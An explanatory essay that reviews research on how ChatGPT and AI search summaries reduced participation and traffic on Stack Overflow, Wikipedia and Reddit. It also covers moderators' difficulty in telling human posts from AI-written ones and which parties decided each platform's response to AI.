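Stack Overflow was shrinking long before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Its users wrote about 110,000 questions and answers a week in 2016 and 60,000 in 2022. Six months after the release, they were writing about 40,000 a week. At the earlier rate of decline, that drop would have taken nearly three years.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were forums for university and research mathematics, a subject in which the free version of ChatGPT was poor. The other two were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese site for programmers. Most users of these two sites couldn't officially get ChatGPT. After six months, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen about 25% relative to the four sites. The fall averaged 15% over the whole period because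 people took up ChatGPT gradually. The true effect was probably larger, since some Russian and Chinese programmers got around the restrictions.

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, measured both visits to Stack Overflow and questions posted there. To estimate what its traffic would have been without ChatGPT, they combined the traffic of other popular websites, weighted to match Stack Overflow's before ChatGPT's release. After the release, Stack Overflow had about a million fewer visitors a day than estimated, a drop of 12%. The number of questions also fell compared with the same months a year earlier.

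Reddit forums on the same programming topics showed no such decline, which Burtch and colleagues attribute to stronger social ties among the forums' members. That may be right, but the forums also carry news, jokes and career advice, which ChatGPT was unlikely to replace. The data also end less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

The two papers differ on who left. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of accounts asking questions rose, which suggests that newcomers left first. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting fell by similar amounts among first-time posters and people with more than 100 posts. Part of the difference arises because the papers measured experience differently. Someone who joined in 2012 and had posted twice looks established by account age but inexperienced by number of posts. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also counted answers, and experts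 have fewer questions to answer when beginners stop asking. The votes posts received hardly changed, so the site was losing good posts along with bad ones.

In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed Stack Overflow for three years after ChatGPT's release. They used an AI model to sort a sample of 54,600 questions by difficulty, concentrating on the programming language Python. The share of basic questions fell from about a third to 7%, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The easy questions disappeared mainly from popular subjects, on which ChatGPT had plenty of training text. Han and colleagues found no similar shift in popular and rare topics between 2019 and 2022, so ChatGPT is a more likely cause than an older trend.

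These percentages are shares of a much smaller total. Stack Exchange's public database shows roughly 4,000 new questions on Stack Overflow in December 2025, compared with about 100,000 a month just before ChatGPT's release. If the shares for Python held across the site, advanced questions fell from about 15,000 a month to 2,000, even though they now make up most of the total.

The earlier decline explains only part of this. If weekly posts had kept falling by 7,000 a year, the site would have lost about 35% of its activity in three years, but it lost about 96% of its questions. Some of the extra loss may have come from people who disliked the company's decisions or the site's habit of closing beginners' questions, but those complaints were old, and the timing points to AI.

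Programmers may also be talking less in public on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Coding Alone?*, a study of activity there, found that individual programmers' output had become less closely tied to how much they took part in public review and discussion.

The last step of the loop, in which models get worse for lack of new text, hasn't happened in programming. Models kept getting better at writing code while activity on Stack Overflow fell. Their developers can train them on documentation, code and users' conversations with chatbots. But as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, those conversations belong to the company that runs the chatbot. A fix for an obscure error that anyone could once have found by searching may now help only one programmer and one AI developer.

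### Wikipedia has lost readers more clearly than editors

In *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) studied almost 25 years of the English Wikipedia and estimate that monthly edits to articles have fallen by 55% since peaking around 2007. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) attributes the loss of editors to problems that other ageing wikis share, including complicated rules and the rejection of newcomers' work.

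The decline has been hard to reverse. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* describes a trial with 244,060 newcomers to 27 Wikipedias, in which a homepage with suggested tasks led slightly more people to make a first edit, but no more of them stayed. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (2026) reports that most editions have kept or increased their number of active administrators since 2018, but the English edition and 13 others, including the German and French ones, have lost some.

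ChatGPT's effect on Wikipedia editing is much harder to see. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared 12 language editions before and after the release and found no significant change in the number of editors for most of them. Reeves and colleagues later compared edits to other pages with edits to articles. On the English Wikipedia, edits to policy pages fell by 22% relative to articles immediately after the release, and edits to policy discussions fell by 25%, but the long-term trends stayed the same. This method can't detect a fall that affected articles and policy pages equally.

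The older decline in Wikipedia's policy discussion matters more for self-government. Edits to policy discussion pages have fallen 78% from their peak, a larger drop than for articles. Editors still make binding decisions, but they now write much less about them.

Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, looked for ChatGPT's effect on Wikipedia articles about particular subjects. They took 2,206 popular articles created since 2020 and had GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT, write its own version of each. They assumed that ChatGPT could more easily replace an article if the two versions were similar. Among articles up to six months old, the similar ones lost about 29,000 views and seven edits a month relative to the others, though the difference in edits was small enough to be chance.

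These losses are only relative. Articles that ChatGPT could imitate kept about the same number of readers and editors, while the rest gained both. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so the articles it couldn't imitate probably included many about recent news, which may have gained readers for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, allow a better test. Google gave them to all American users in May 2024 but didn't start introducing them in the European Union until 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared search visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the same articles in German. The average English article went from 4,222 monthly search visits before May 2024 to 3,559 in the rest of that year, and the average German one from 624 to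 557. Both fell, so the effect of the summaries is the extra fall in English:

(3,559 ÷ 4,222) ÷ (557 ÷ 624) = about 0.945

English articles therefore lost about 5.5% of their search visits. The same comparison with French gave 4.8%. The loss comes to roughly 100 million visits a month. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on people who saw the summaries was probably larger.

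Human traffic to Wikipedia has dropped by 8%, according to *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026). Jimmy Wales called this "meaningful" but "not a disaster", since the site relies on donations rather than advertising.

Reddit seemed to benefit from AI Overviews at first. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that Reddit forums got more comments from more people after the summaries appeared, perhaps because the summaries often linked to Reddit. By autumn 2026, Reddit was losing visits too. In October, search engines sent it over a million fewer visitors a week on average, according to Reuters' *Reddit Puts Logged in Experience First As Google AI Hits Traffic* (2026). Reddit warned that if this continued, its daily users could fall by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter.

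### Telling people from machines

AI also gives the remaining volunteers more to do. Gilbert explains that AskHistorians' moderators used to spend their time judging whether an author knew the subject, and now also have to judge whether the author is human.

She cites estimates that AI produces about 5% of the content on Reddit and Wikipedia, but as much as 40% on LinkedIn, and partly credits volunteer moderators for the difference. Such estimates depend on AI detectors, which make mistakes, and one of her sources sells AI detectors.

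Even a moderator who is good at spotting AI writing will wrongly accuse many people if most posts are human-written. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are AI-written, and a moderator catches 90% of those but also mistakes 5% of the human posts for AI. She would remove 45 AI-written posts and about 48 human ones, so more than half of her removals would be mistakes.

Gilbert says that members of AskHistorians increasingly accuse each other of using AI, and that the accused are often real experts. One was a famous historian who had taken part for years. People who learned English as a second language and people with disabilities are accused especially often. The moderators delete all public accusations, but they have also banned real people by mistake, and some people they wrongly flagged have withdrawn from the forum.

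Other Reddit moderators have similar problems. Travis Lloyd, Joseph Reagle and Mor Naaman interviewed 15 of them. The moderators had no dependable detector and relied on slow, unreliable signs of AI use. Lloyd, Naaman and two colleagues later examined the rules of more than 300,000 public forums. Few had a rule about AI, but the number that did more than doubled in a year.

Handing difficult decisions to an AI model would save time, but Alipour and colleagues found that language models did worse on cases that moderators had disputed than on clear ones. The study excluded data from after ChatGPT's release, so it didn't test whether a model can recognise AI writing.

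Wikipedia's editors also have more checking to do. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites research in which language models made complicated editing tasks easier to attempt but left editors responsible for verifying the results. A newcomer can now produce a long article with plausible references in minutes, and someone else may have to look up every reference.

### Who decided how to respond

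On October 29, 2026, Reddit announced that it would become mainly a site for logged-in users. Fischer (2026) reports in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* that the company planned to start testing this outside the United States before the end of the year. Visitors without an account would still see the homepage and any page they reached from a search engine or a shared link. Reddit hadn't yet decided what else they could read.

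Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that closing forums to people without accounts would improve the site, help Reddit target advertising and stop bots from scraping its data. He had previously resisted the idea because he believed in an open internet. Reddit's users had written mostly in forums that anyone could read, and they had no vote on the change. They don't have to give their real names, but someone who only wants to browse a forum on addiction may now have to open an account.

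Reddit's executives also decide whether Google keeps its licence. In July 2026 they were reconsidering it because AI Overviews kept readers away, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in StockStory's *Why Reddit (RDDT) Stock Is Trading Lower Today* (2026). International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) made this sound like a settled decision. In October Reddit said only that it would keep licensing its content to others.

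Reddit has good financial reasons to hesitate. Google pays about $15 million a quarter for its licence. Huffman says that over 80% of Reddit's income comes from its app and from logged-in users, so other users account for at most a fifth, or about $170 million of the $847 million it earned from advertising in the third quarter. If AI Overviews reduced that revenue by a tenth, Reddit could lose more than Google pays. Contributors have different interests. Some would gladly see the company lose income to keep their posts out of AI models, while others want as many people as possible to read their advice, even through Google.

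Stack Overflow has responded by relying less on its public site. It sells companies private question-and-answer software for their staff and licenses the public archive to Google and OpenAI. In 2025 it introduced an AI assistant that answers questions from the archive. In 2024 it stopped posting its bulk downloads to the Internet Archive and began offering them through users' accounts, subject to the condition about AI training. Some users have continued to post copies elsewhere, as the open licence allows.

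The company made these decisions without a binding vote by contributors, although the strike of 2023 had forced it to keep the downloads available. Another strike might have less effect, because a site with 4,000 questions a month can manage without moderators for longer than one with 100,000, especially if its owner earns money elsewhere. The company still needs some new answers, because AI developers have less reason to keep paying to license an archive that has stopped growing. Burtch and colleagues warned in 2024 that falling participation could undermine these licences.

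Wikipedia's editors and the foundation have divided the response between them. Editors of the English edition banned AI-written text, with a few narrow exceptions, after what Reeves and colleagues call a long and "at times heated" series of discussions. They also run a cleanup project and have a rule for quickly deleting AI-written pages that nobody has reviewed. Each language edition sets its own rules, and German editors have considered a complete ban. Wales told AFP, the French news agency, that "we would not let [AI] edit directly", but the editors made that decision and could change it without him.

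The Wikimedia Foundation decides what to do about scrapers. In 2025 it reported that bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the requests that cost it most to serve, because they often fetch pages that few people read. Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales said in June 2026 that the site was "starting to block the ones who aren't behaving themselves". The foundation can stop a company from overloading its servers, but the company can still get the text because anyone may download it.

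Contributors thus have more say over what people may add to a site than over what AI developers may take from it.

| Decision | Who made it | Contributors' part |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on AI-written posts in a Reddit forum | The forum's moderators | Binding for moderators; members usually have no vote |
| Reddit's move to logged-in users | The company | None |
| Renewal of Google's licence for Reddit | The company | None |
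| Removal of AI-written answers on Stack Overflow | The company and moderators | Moderators won it back by striking |
| Conditions on Stack Overflow's downloads | The company | None |
| Ban on AI-written text in the English Wikipedia | Its editors | Binding |
| Blocking of scrapers at Wikipedia | The foundation | Advisory |

OpenStreetMap and Archive of Our Own are partial exceptions, because mappers vote on any new licence and writers can restrict access to their own stories.

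### Whether a vote or a payment would keep people writing

Giving contributors a vote or a payment would not bring back a programmer who can get an answer from a chatbot in ten seconds. Much of Stack Overflow's decline comes from people no longer needing to ask their questions in public, which would have happened under any owner. A vote or a payment could help only with people who still have a reason to contribute, such as those who answer, edit and moderate, but who may stop because they resent what happens to their work.

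Some volunteers resent the use of their data to train AI. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) draws on interviews with people it calls reluctant data contributors, who would withdraw their data from AI training if they could. They include volunteers who know how companies use their data and object to it. Often their only option is to stop using the service. Interviews like these can't measure how many people leave for this reason.

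About 360,000 people have shared some six million pictures on the photo-sharing site Unsplash, most of them free for anyone to use. In 2020 the site released 25,000 of these pictures as a dataset for AI research. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (2024) found that photographers whose pictures were in the dataset left the site at a higher rate and added new pictures more slowly than photographers whose pictures weren't. Professionals and successful photographers reacted more strongly than amateurs.

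This is the best evidence that AI training can itself put contributors off. The effect may be smaller on forums and encyclopedias, where most people are amateurs and have no sales to protect. Photographers can also delete their pictures from Unsplash, whereas Wikipedia's editors can't withdraw an article. In 2022 Unsplash started a paid service whose licence forbids AI training. Photographers who join get both money and this protection, so their enthusiasm wouldn't show which they wanted.

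Payment could also backfire. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a platform that shares part of its AI revenue equally among creators who let it train on their work. In the model, some creators who would otherwise have quit stay to collect the money. Their work improves the AI, and the AI then takes more sales from human creators. Volunteers have no sales to lose, but a forum that paid for training text might keep people who write for AI developers while its human readers leave. Small payments might also discourage people who write for pleasure.

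There is less evidence about whether giving contributors more control helps a community stay active. Wikipedia's editors have more power than Stack Overflow's contributors, and Wikipedia has kept far more of its activity since ChatGPT. But an encyclopedia would probably have lost less anyway, because its editors don't depend on a steady supply of questions. Wikipedia's editors also already had most of their present power when their numbers were falling fastest.

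None of these studies asked volunteers whether a binding vote on AI licensing, or a share of the income, would keep them contributing, and none tested the effect of offering either. Stack Exchange could run such an experiment fairly easily, because its more than 180 sites have separate communities. It could let users on a randomly chosen half of the sites decide whether the company may sell AI developers access to their answers, then count how many people on each site were still answering questions a year later. The company would have to honour the votes, even if that left it with less to sell to Google and OpenAI.
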